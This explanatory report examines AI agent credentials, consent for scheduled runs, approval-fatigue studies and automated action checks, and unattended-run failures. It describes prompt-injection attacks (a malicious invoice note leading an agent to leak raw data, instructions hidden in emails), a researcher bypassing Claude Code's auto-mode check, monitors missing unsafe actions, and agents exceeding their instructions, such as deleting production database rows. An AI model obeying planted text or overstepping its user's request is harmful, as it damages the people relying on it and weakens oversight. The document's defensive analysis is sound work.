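Suppose the shop's manager builds the refund agent, connects it with her own login and publishes it so that staff can chat with it too. Her account can open every order and refund up to 5,000 dollars, while the employee's account can refund only up to 100. A customer's email can then start a run at three in the morning with the manager's limit. A temporary worker in the warehouse might also get the agent to look up orders that he isn't allowed to open himself. The overnight run has more authority and less supervision than a noon run on the employee's login,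 and most managers would choose the opposite.

Administrators can stop this by blocking maker credentials. A Microsoft notice republished by itelio gives 25 August 2026 as the control's general release date and says it is off by default. Turning it on is disruptive because, according to Microsoft, every tool in the affected workspaces immediately switches to the user's login. The block also covers other stored credentials, such as the keys that programs use to identify themselves. Microsoft's *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026) describes a milder measure, still in development in July, that would let authors build agents with their own credentials but stop them from sharing those agents.

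Microsoft has also been working on triggers that run with end-user credentials, meaning the login of the person the agent works for. They are part of a preview planned for 30 July 2026, the announcement of which itelio also republished. An earlier announcement, reposted by Ferreira in *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation*, gives the steps. The agent's author sets the trigger to use end-user credentials and shares the agent. Each user then gets a notification, configures the agent and enables it to work in the background on her behalf.

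The user still arranges access beforehand and needn't be present during the run, but the agent now has her rights instead of its author's, and she switched it on herself. This is better for an agent that sorts each salesperson's own inbox, because the salespeople no longer all work through one colleague's account.

It would help the furniture shop less, because complaints go to a shared inbox. One employee would have to enable the agent in her name, and every overnight refund would then be issued under that name. If three employees enabled the agent, one email might start three runs. Existing triggers built on Power Automate presumably still use maker credentials.

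The feature is also late. Ferreira announced general release for 2 June 2025, but Microsoft's *Share Autonomous Agents to End Users (Run-Only)* (2026), which seems to describe the same feature, gives January 2027. It's unclear how the new triggers would work with a block on maker credentials, since Microsoft says that under the block every trigger must involve an active user. An organisation that wants both should test them together first.

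### Shared connections in Slack

The builder of an OpenAI workspace agent chooses how the agent logs in to each app. With an "end-user account", everyone who runs the agent signs in as themselves. With an "agent-owned account", the agent uses one shared connection, and nobody has to sign in during the run. In ChatGPT, the agent can use the caller's own connection where the app supports it. In Slack, it generally uses a shared or builder-configured connection because, OpenAI says, Slack "cannot pause the run to authenticate each invoking user".

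"Agent-owned" is a slightly misleading name because the builder can connect her personal account. If she does, anyone who can use the agent may be able to read her data or act as her. OpenAI instead recommends a service account, which belongs to no particular person.

Whose login a run uses depends more on whether the software can stop and ask someone to sign in than on what triggered the run. The software can usually ask when a person makes the request, but Slack is an exception. An employee who mentions the agent in a Slack channel has started a called run and is waiting for the answer, yet the agent uses the same shared connection that it would use in an overnight run.

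A shared agent can also use one person's login while following instructions written by someone else. OpenAI lets an agent's owner give colleagues editing rights, which allow them to rewrite its instructions and publish a new version. While the agent is live in Slack, only the owner can add or update its apps. The agent may therefore act through the owner's account on instructions the owner hasn't read.

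### Claude's scheduled tasks

In Claude Code's simpler arrangement, a cloud task always acts as its owner. Each task belongs to one person's account, and she can't share it with teammates. Anthropic says that commits (saved changes to code) carry her GitHub name and that Slack messages come from her account. A colleague can't use her permissions by chatting with the task, though he could with an agent on maker credentials. An outsider may still be able to start a run that uses her permissions, for example by opening a pull request if she has added that trigger.

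The task gets the owner's exemptions along with her ordinary rights. When it runs on Anthropic's cloud, GitHub applies its branch rules to the access the owner connected. If the shop's web developer can bypass the rule that protects the live website, her nightly task can too. The shop presumably gave her that exemption because it trusts her judgement in an emergency, but the task can use it without her deciding to.

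### Entra Agent ID

Microsoft also lets an agent act under its own identity, without borrowing anyone's rights. These identities come from Entra Agent ID, part of Entra, the Microsoft directory service that organisations use to control who can sign in to what. Microsoft created them partly to distinguish agents' actions from employees' and to keep agents out of the most powerful security roles.

An agent identity has no password or other credentials of its own. According to Microsoft, a template called a blueprint holds the credentials and obtains tokens for every agent made from it, so an access rule set on the blueprint applies to all of them. Agents that work on demand for a signed-in user get delegated permissions, while agents that run in the background use their own identities. If a background agent needs something that only a user can have, such as a mailbox, the organisation can also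 give it a user account paired with that one agent.

This looks like the best fit for the shop. The refund agent could read the complaints inbox and order records and issue refunds of up to 100 dollars, and the manager's higher limit wouldn't apply to it. Microsoft says that agents with their own identities can reach only what someone has shared with them. It advises against giving an agent an ordinary staff account instead, because access rules designed for people don't apply correctly to agents, and routine checks on staff accounts can wrongly remove an agent's access.

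According to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*, every new Copilot Studio agent now gets one of these identities, and administrators can't opt out. Microsoft has given different start dates (March, May and July 2026), so it's worth checking whether agents created that spring or summer have one.

An agent with its own identity may not use it for everything, however. The Copilot Studio setting for tool logins offers maker credentials, end-user credentials or both, so an agent could apparently have its own directory entry and still pay refunds as the manager. Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* (2026) tells administrators to distinguish between an agent identity, an agent acting for a user and an agent with a user account, because access works differently for each. KBY Technologies says that a rule aimed at human users doesn't cover agents' user accounts,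 and that applying such rules to agents requires extra licences. A small company may therefore be able to see its agents' identities but not set those rules for them.

### Whether a schedule counts as consent

A login determines what an agent can do, but it doesn't show whether anyone agreed to a particular action. If an agent uses a manager's login to issue a refund while she is asleep, the payment service accepts it because her account is allowed to issue refunds and the service can't detect that she is asleep.

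Under Anthropic's rule, a saved prompt is an assignment, not consent. Anthropic's reason is that the trigger that starts a task shows only that an authorised session on the owner's account stored the prompt earlier. The owner may know nothing about what the agent has found since.

This can seem too strict, because people often consent to things in advance. Someone who sets up a standing order for her rent doesn't approve it every month, but the bank still has her permission to pay. If the manager writes "refund damaged goods up to the price paid" and sets the agent to run at seven, she has made a decision, possibly a more careful one than she would make with forty complaints in front of her. There is little point in scheduling the refunds if she also has to approve each one. OpenAI partly accepts this reasoning, since it lets a builder set an app's write actions to "Never ask".

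The argument seems right for a 90-dollar lamp, because the manager knew roughly what the lamps cost and that some would arrive broken. But her prompt doesn't fix the amount or the recipient, as a standing order does.

Suppose that in June a café writes in with photographs showing cracked legs on all twelve chairs it bought for 200 dollars each. It asks the shop to send the 2,400 dollars to a new bank account because it has closed the old one. The manager's words cover this, since the chairs are damaged and the amount is the price paid. But she never considered twelve identical faults, which might give the shop a claim against its supplier, or a change of bank account, which might be a sign of fraud. If someone had described the case to her in March, she would probably have asked to see it first.

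She authorised a kind of payment, and this refund is arguably of that kind. But she said nothing about new bank accounts because she hadn't thought of them, and it would be strange to treat her silence as consent. The refund therefore falls within the assignment even though she hasn't consented to it. On Anthropic's distinction, the agent can still read the email, check the order and prepare the refund, but the saved prompt doesn't settle whether it should pay.

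A carelessly worded saved prompt can give outsiders authority over a run. Claude isn't supposed to follow instructions in the untrusted text that another program sends when it starts a task, unless the saved prompt includes an instruction to do so. A saved prompt to investigate the alert in that text is fairly safe, but a prompt to follow any instructions in the text gives advance consent to requests from anyone who has the secret token.

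Advance consent is more convincing when the owner sets limits and the software enforces them. If the payment app supported limits like OpenAI's restriction on email recipients, the manager could allow refunds of up to 100 dollars and only to the card the customer paid with. The agent then couldn't pay the café, however it interpreted her prompt. But she can only limit the risks she thinks of. If she caps the amount but forgets to restrict the recipient, a dishonest customer can still have 90 dollars sent to any account.

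### Logs, accountability and staff who leave

Now suppose there was no limit, the agent paid the café, and the shop's accountant wants to know who made the payment. If the agent used the manager's login, the payment service's records will probably show her name and may not show that the agent paid while she was asleep. If it used a shared account, they will show that account, which several agents and people may use. If it used its own identity, they can show that the agent made the payment. Microsoft (2026) announced a preview of agent identities for Dataverse, its business database, in which administrators give an agent its own security role and follow its actions in the audit logs.

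The agent vendor's logs can fill some of the gaps. For enterprise and education customers, OpenAI logs changes to triggers, calls to connectors and how the agent's login to a connector was resolved. Nobody can alter the exported files, and nearly all events appear in them within 30 minutes. The accountant could match the time of the payment to a run and see what started it. Anthropic also keeps each run of a Claude Code task as a session that the task's owner can open. Because the task belongs to her account, a colleague may have to wait until she is back from holiday.

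Even a complete log doesn't settle who is accountable. The manager's name is on the payment, but a colleague may have rewritten the instructions, and a customer's email started the run. Putting only the agent's name on it could be worse, because everyone can say it was someone else's agent. For agents with Entra identities, Microsoft separates the owner, who looks after the technical side, from the sponsor, who is accountable to the business for the agent and decides matters such as whether to keep it. At the shop, the web developer could be the owner and the head of customer service the sponsor. Larger organisations may struggle to fill these roles. Microsoft (2026) says that customers have registered more than 50 million agents in its Agent 365 management service since May, and that this raises questions including who owns each one.

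Ownership matters most when somebody leaves. If the manager resigns, the shop should close her account, and any agent that uses her login will then stop working, perhaps before anyone remembers that it depended on her account. Keeping the account open so that the refunds continue would be worse, because the shop would be paying customers in the name of someone who no longer works there.

The products differ in what happens when an owner leaves her job. A Claude Code task that loses its owner's GitHub connection skips its runs for up to 72 hours and then turns off. Since she couldn't share the task, a colleague who wants it back will probably have to rebuild it under his own account. A service account connected to an OpenAI workspace agent doesn't depend on one person's employment, but the agent still has an owner. Colleagues with editing rights can't transfer the agent to themselves, so the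 owner needs to hand it over before her last day.

In *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*, Moore (2026) presents Microsoft's new agent accounts partly as an answer to this problem, since the agents belong to the organisation and "persist beyond any one individual's role or tenure". The refunds would continue after the manager left, but the agent would also keep its access, even if nobody still there understood what it did. Somebody eventually has to decide to delete the agent. In Copilot Studio, deleting an agent also deletes its identity, so KBY Technologies advises exporting the audit trail first.

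## Whether step-by-step human approval prevents harm

The payment service will accept a bad refund from the refund agent under any login with permission to make it, so somebody has to stop it first. In a called run, the shop relies on the employee at her desk, who sees an approval prompt such as "Pay 90 dollars?" and can refuse. The case for called skills assumes she will refuse when she should. Several studies from 2026 measured how often people do.

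### An experiment with 1,053 testers

The largest study appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that new sessions on most plans would use an automated action check instead of asking the user to approve each action. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, in which they worked in a purpose-built environment and answered approval prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

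Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the automated check, blocked 937, or 89.0%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused just 6 that auto mode had allowed, and neither would have stopped the remaining 110. For these commands, having a tester review everything auto mode allowed would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This supports the guess that an employee with forty refunds to approve will read the last one less carefully than the first. But tiredness is only part of the problem, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

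### What the artificial setting leaves out

The testers had little at stake. The code wasn't theirs, and a wrong click wouldn't lose anyone's data. A developer about to wipe her own database may check more carefully, and so may a shop employee who has to explain a missing 900 dollars to her manager. But the testers knew they were under evaluation, which might have made them more careful than usual. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

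The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for an automated check to catch. A mistaken refund often looks like a correct one. If the agent pays 90 dollars to the wrong customer, the employee may notice because she spoke to the right one an hour ago, but a model without access to that call has little information with which to detect the mistake.

A check that blocked everything would have scored 100% in this experiment, so it matters how often auto mode blocks safe actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in a different test, an earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's staff, so its results didn't come from refusing everything.

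The fall from 17% to 5% also needs some care, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, and the testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked faster.

The exact figure of 13.6% may therefore not hold elsewhere. But none of these problems seems big enough to explain a gap of 800 to 6, and the experiment shows that a click on "approve" is weak evidence that anyone read the request.

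### Why people approve nearly everything

Outside the experiment, Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate doesn't show carelessness by itself, because if 999 commands in a thousand are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. It looks worrying mainly because the tester study suggests that people also approve most dangerous commands.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. Users see a plan before the work starts and can compare it with what they wanted. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes plan approval as a single decision that replaces many step-by-step prompts. People pay more attention to plans, although they may reject one because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous. A plan can also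 be too general to reveal the problem. If the refund agent's plan for the café's twelve cracked chairs listed only checking the order and refunding the price paid, the manager would probably approve it without learning about the new bank account.

People can see so many approval prompts that they stop reading them, a problem usually called approval fatigue. Many users go further and turn off some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line in June had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system) run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

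Some approval prompts would be hard to judge even for a well-rested reviewer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information to decide. For example, one agent asked to run a setup script. The request looked routine, but approving it allowed whatever code the script contained.

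Developers who read code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving an agent's actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully read most or all of the code their agents wrote, the share was 61%. It was 70% among developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. The survey relies on self-reports and can't show causes, but training staff about past accidents probably won't do much to reduce approval fatigue.

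Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review the remaining approval prompts less closely, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards. Human approval may therefore be a weaker check when developers delegate more.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely people checked depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. The researchers advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. For example, software shouldn't stop requiring approval for refunds just because an employee has approved thirty in a row.

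Attackers could deliberately tire reviewers, or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates both kinds of attack.

### Two studies in which people caught more

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

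Participants who had to decide on every action blocked about 60% of those seven. In a second group, where a model reviewed the actions, about 54% of the overreach was blocked. With groups this small, the difference doesn't mean much, but it is far smaller than the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

Yan had a third group set standing rules in advance. For each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decisions until the action came up, and then they mostly said yes. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

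*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines why an approval prompt about a single step can hide the harm. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. A malicious note in one of the documents leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The action is wrong because of what happened several steps earlier, which an ordinary prompt doesn't show.

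Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of them harmful. The volunteers approved 55.0% of the harmful requests when they saw a short description of the action, 43.3% when they saw its exact details, and 32.5% when they also saw the user's original instruction and a full log. They approved 24.2% with a fourth display, which used the same facts as the log but spelled out the combined effect of the steps. The researchers acknowledge that this last improvement may be due to chance, but the overall trend is fairly convincing.

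However, decisions took longer with better information. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds with the fourth display. At those rates, forty refunds would take about 11 and 22 minutes respectively.

| Study | Reviewers | Bad requests | Share people refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
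| Yan, approval of every action | People without a software background | 7 of 18 | About 60% |

The proportion of bad requests probably explains much of the gap. When half the requests are bad, a participant soon learns to look for them. The Anthropic study had one bad request, possibly after dozens of harmless ones, and most real work is closer to that. If the refund agent makes one mistake in a hundred, the employee may approve refunds for days before she sees one she should refuse. The two smaller studies also asked for far fewer decisions, and Yan described the actions in everyday language. So people can review an agent's actions reasonably well under good conditions, but a busy support desk has few of those conditions.

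### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, because an experiment with a planted command can't show whether approval prevents damage in practice. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 meant damage to live systems, such as deleting rows from a company's production database. At that level or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

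This is better evidence than the experiment in one way, because the users were doing their own work. But the sessions were a selected group. They all came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged all of them.

The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't show which mode had serious harm more often overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and that the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. The manual sessions would then include 63 with serious harm and the auto mode sessions 72, so auto mode would look worse overall despite its lower percentage. The real numbers might just as easily make it look better.

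Users had also chosen their own mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. People who chose it early may have had tidier projects or given clearer instructions. A model graded the sessions, so any consistent error in grading one kind would affect the comparison.

Manually approved sessions do not look clearly safer in this comparison. If manual approval prevented most serious harm, one would expect them to, even in data this rough.

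### Approving less and interrupting more

People can also supervise an agent by interrupting it when needed, rather than approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that as Claude Code users gained experience, they more often let it run without manual approval and also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

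Anthropic interprets this as people switching from checking each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, and they may have differed from other users from the start.

Most interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where it was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% therefore shows that experienced users still pay some attention, but not that they catch dangerous actions more often.

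Interrupting an agent also works only if someone is watching. An approval prompt holds the action until someone answers, so if the employee has gone to lunch, the refund waits. If she relies on interrupting, the refund goes ahead unless she sees it in time to stop it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) calls this real-time monitoring, which means observing the agent and pausing or stopping it while it works. This can be practical with a coding agent, because a wrong turn may take several minutes and leave changes that a developer can undo, but a payment may go through in a second, before anyone can stop it.

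An unattended run therefore has nobody to interrupt it, though it can still wait for someone to approve a step. This makes the February findings hard to use in defence of scheduled agents, because they show experienced people replacing approval with interruption, which works only while they are watching.

### Autonomy and risk in 998,481 actions

The February study also looked beyond Claude Code, at agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, or single actions, by these agents and had Claude score each one from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. It then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

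Some of the most autonomous work was almost harmless. Routine "heartbeat" checks, in which an agent checks that a system is still running properly, scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Watching an inbox and alerting staff to urgent messages scored 7.5 and 1.7. Retrieving patients' medical records on request scored only 3.2 for autonomy but 4.4 for risk. Requiring approval before every heartbeat check would bring almost no benefit and take up attention that would be more useful for the medical records.

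These scores are rough because Claude judged each action in isolation and couldn't tell whether a person reviewed the result later, or whether the action was real or part of a test. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, but Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which the shop's refund agent does in nearly every run. Software work made up almost half of the sample and customer service only a few per cent, so the average is a poor guide to an agent that deals with the public all day.

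Based on these results, Anthropic warns governments against requiring a person to approve every action, saying this would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells agents and has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the experiments by other researchers also support the point that requiring people to click "approve" doesn't ensure that they review the action.

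### Doubts about the automated check

Simon Willison (2026) has reservations about letting a model decide which commands to allow, even if it catches most dangerous commands and people miss most of them. He agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. But he points out that the model still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more confirmation of the results from outside Anthropic. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in content that it reads, such as a web page or an email.

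In a test commissioned by Anthropic, the outside firm Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. The check may deserve less credit than this suggests, because Anthropic reports that attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with no check at all. The models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks. Apollo Research separately wrote synthetic attacks aimed at the check itself, which missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

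Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past the check, as Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Both concluded that people should run unattended coding agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach. This is the access view again, and its advantage is that it doesn't depend on a human or a model making the right judgement each time.

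Auto mode can also fail when nobody is attacking it. It decides whether to allow an action by checking the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or search results. Anthropic left these out so that neither the agent nor a hostile document could improperly influence the decision. In a test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, auto mode missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the missed cases, it detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic admits that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

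The miss rate was far higher in an independent stress test. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the agent could easily act on the wrong thing. In one type, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computing cluster where other people's jobs have very similar names. Across all the requests, the agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were unsafe. The check failed to stop 115 of the unsafe actions, or 81.0%.

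Fifty-one of the misses were by design. They were edits to files inside the user's project, which auto mode doesn't examine because a developer can review and undo them. But it still missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did examine, and it blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. It seemed to treat large batches of changes as suspicious but precise single changes as fine, even those that affected somebody else's job.

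Ji and colleagues say that their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also tested one model in April, months before Anthropic published its improvements. No people reviewed the same 253 actions, so the test can't show whether a person would have done better, although someone who knew the name of their own job would presumably have a good chance of doing so.

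Together, the results suggest that the check is good at recognising dangerous kinds of action but poor at telling whether a particular action is what the user meant. A careful employee has nearly the opposite strengths. She may approve an unreadable command without thinking, but she can better judge what was intended because she knows, for example, which customer phoned.

Other vendors use similar checks. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats lead to an interruption. Interruptions are therefore rare, but these figures don't measure how often the check makes the right decision.

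### What carries over to unattended runs

All the human results above come from people who were at a screen while the agent worked, or from experiments that imitated this. Most of the work was also short. In the February study, the median turn lasted around 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. Applying these results to agents that start when nobody may be watching, such as a refund agent that starts at three in the morning, takes some guesswork.

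Approval changes the most when an agent runs overnight. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, one drawback of frequent approval requests is that users can't start a large task "and walk away", and an overnight run is an extreme case of this. An employee who finds forty saved requests at 9 a.m. is in some ways worse off than the testers were, because she never saw the work that led to each one. But she can read slowly without holding up a task, and she understands refunds better than most people understand shell commands. None of these studies tested a queue like hers, so it is unclear whether she would do better or worse than 13.6%.

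She might instead let the payments go ahead and read the log at nine in the morning. The evidence on human review probably transfers best to this case, since reading a log is much the same task however the run started. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found in three user studies that people missed errors when they reviewed lists of an agent's steps. An improved display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which developers described their oversight as spot-checking rather than full review. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop isn't a meaningful control if the person gets the wrong evidence or arrives after the change has happened, as she would here.

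The automated check is easier to apply to unattended agents because its performance doesn't drop with fatigue and it doesn't need anyone to be awake. According to Anthropic, the self-driving company Nuro already relies on it, using auto mode for research agents that work overnight and leave finished code for people to review in the morning. If an agent attempted one clearly dangerous action a week, then at the rates in the tester study, a person approving each action would let through about 45 of the 52 attempts in a year, and the check would let through about six.

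But nobody would be there for those six. The check also has less information in a scheduled run, where it may have only a saved prompt from months ago. In an interactive session, it can read everything the user has typed that day, including her corrections. Having less information could make it worse at judging what she permitted, though Ji and colleagues found no clear link between vaguer wording and more missed actions.

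After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code's auto mode normally hands the decision to the user. Anthropic says that if a program started Claude Code with no screen for a person to answer on, the software ends the run instead. Anthropic's cloud tasks wait for someone to answer. Stopping is the safer choice, but it can leave a task half done.

Some unattended runs also lack the check by default. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that in November auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, while command-line runs started by a program still began in manual mode. An organisation that has read about the 89% figure would need to confirm that its own overnight runs use the check.

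The 89% also comes from coding. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its apps, which brings it into ordinary office work, but the published results are for Claude Code only. Auto mode's rules there concern matters such as deleting data, leaking secrets and bypassing security, and they don't obviously prohibit a refund to the wrong customer.

The employee's presence at noon therefore protects the shop less than was assumed in the case for called skills, at least if her job is to click through prompts. But she also judged that this complaint needed a refund today. Neither the tester study nor the stress test measured how many bad refunds that kind of judgement prevents, and an automated check can't replace it at three in the morning.

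## How unattended runs fail and how long it takes to notice

A refund skill can misread the policy, open the wrong order or pay twice, whether an employee calls it or an email starts it at three in the morning. Unattended runs also fail in a few ways of their own, but the bigger difference is usually how long a mistake goes unnoticed. An employee who calls the skill will probably see a strange refund within minutes. After an overnight run, the shop may not find out until a customer complains, which is unlikely if the refund was too large.

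### Text from outsiders

An agent receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and a model can mistake the material for instructions. Anyone who can write to the shop's complaints address can try to give the refund agent orders. Runs that people call have this problem too, but an event trigger lets the sender keep trying without anyone seeing the emails first.

Copilot Studio and Claude Code handle the text that comes with a trigger in nearly opposite ways. Microsoft suggests that authors put instructions in the payloads when a Copilot Studio agent has several triggers, so that each event comes with its own instructions. When a database row changes, for example, the default payload contains the row and an instruction to use its content. The agent therefore receives the author's instruction together with whatever somebody typed into the row, and it has to use the typed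 text without obeying it.

Claude Code applies a stricter rule to text that another program sends with a trigger. Anthropic labels this text as untrusted, so that Claude should act on it only if the saved prompt says to, even if the task's secret token leaks. The label doesn't cover what Claude reads later, such as an email it opens halfway through the run, which is handled as it would be in any other session.

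Microsoft relies more on other defences. It says that Copilot Studio scans incoming text for common attempts to plant instructions, and that its Defender security software can inspect an agent's actions during a run and block misuse. Anthropic's label works only if the model follows it. With no further check, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeed 0.09% of the time, or about once in 1,100 attempts. Nobody could get an employee to call a skill on 1,100 strange emails, but an event trigger that accepts sixty a day would process that many in under three weeks. This is only a rough guide, because a skilled attacker would do better than average and a mail filter might stop most of the emails.

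Outside text can also cause trouble when nobody is attacking. Microsoft warns that payloads may contain sensitive information, which an agent can then copy elsewhere. Its example is an agent that turns incoming emails into database rows. If a customer mentions an illness while complaining about a chair, an employee would probably leave the illness out, but the agent might put it in a table that the whole sales team can read.

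### Runs that never happen

An employee who calls a skill notices if nothing happens because she is waiting for the result, but when nobody is waiting, it is easy to overlook that a run never happened.

Unattended runs may never start, or may start at the wrong time. Claude Code limits how many GitHub events can start runs each hour and drops any above the limit, so some proposed code changes may get no review if many arrive at once. Microsoft may slow down an agent whose triggers fire too often. If an organisation's administrator turns off Claude Code's scheduled tasks, the existing ones stop running. Developers who write a schedule as a bare cron expression, a compact code for recurring times, have to give the hours in UTC. If a developer in New York enters nine o'clock, the task runs at four or five in the morning local time, before the emails it was meant to summarise have arrived.

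Missed runs are hardest to notice when a task reports only problems. If the shop's agent emails the manager only when it finds a suspicious refund, a week without emails could mean that there were no suspicious refunds or that the agent hasn't run since Monday.

The untrusted label can itself make a run fail silently. If the owner's saved prompt doesn't refer to the incoming text, Claude treats that text as background. A monitoring tool could then report that the shop's website is down and start a run that does nothing about it. The label is still a sensible default, because ignoring a real alert is usually less harmful than obeying a false one. But the owner should test the task with a realistic alert before relying on it.

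### What "Succeeded" means

The status of an unattended run can be misleading. Claude Code lets owners filter past runs by "Succeeded", "Failed" and "Cancelled". Anthropic explains that these labels describe how the session ended, so "Succeeded" means only that the software reported no failure, not that Claude completed the work. The owner can check the transcript, the full record of the session, for missing connector tools, blocked network requests or parts of the job that Claude couldn't finish.

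Suppose the shop's web developer asks Claude to open the live website every night and test the checkout. By default, a cloud task can reach only a list of approved addresses, mainly for things programmers need, such as software libraries. The shop's site probably isn't on the list. Claude might try the site, fail and explain the problem clearly in its final message. But the task's history labels only errors and cancellations, so this run would look the same there as one in which the checkout worked.

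The other two labels can also be misleading. If the developer archives the session of a successful run, the run's status changes to "Cancelled". "Failed" can mean that somebody archived the session before the run started.

Anthropic tells owners to open the run and read the transcript. That is reasonable for one run a night, but nobody at the shop will read sixty transcripts a day, and people miss errors in transcripts even when they read them. It is more practical to check for the result itself, such as a new entry in the payment records, because a run's status doesn't show whether the customer got her money.

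A log can be misleading in the same way. Some developers use the variable Activity.Text to keep a log for their Copilot Studio agents. Microsoft warns that this variable is sometimes empty in Teams, its workplace chat service, for example after an agent uses a knowledge source. A blank line may therefore appear in the log even when nothing went wrong.

Undetected mistakes also build up over a long run. Former OpenAI engineer Shyamal Anadkat says in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps "becomes chaotic over a 20-step autonomous workflow." If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, all 20 steps go right only 36% of the time. Someone who watched and fixed half of the errors would raise this to 60%. If she caught only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, it would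 be 41%. Models have improved since February and often correct themselves, so these figures only illustrate how errors add up. A person who supervises a long run can probably help quite a lot, but only if she is attentive.

### Microsoft's ten misconfigurations

Some failures begin with a setting that somebody chose months before the run. In February 2026, Microsoft published a list of ten mistakes it sees in organisations' agents, with searches that security staff can run to find each one.

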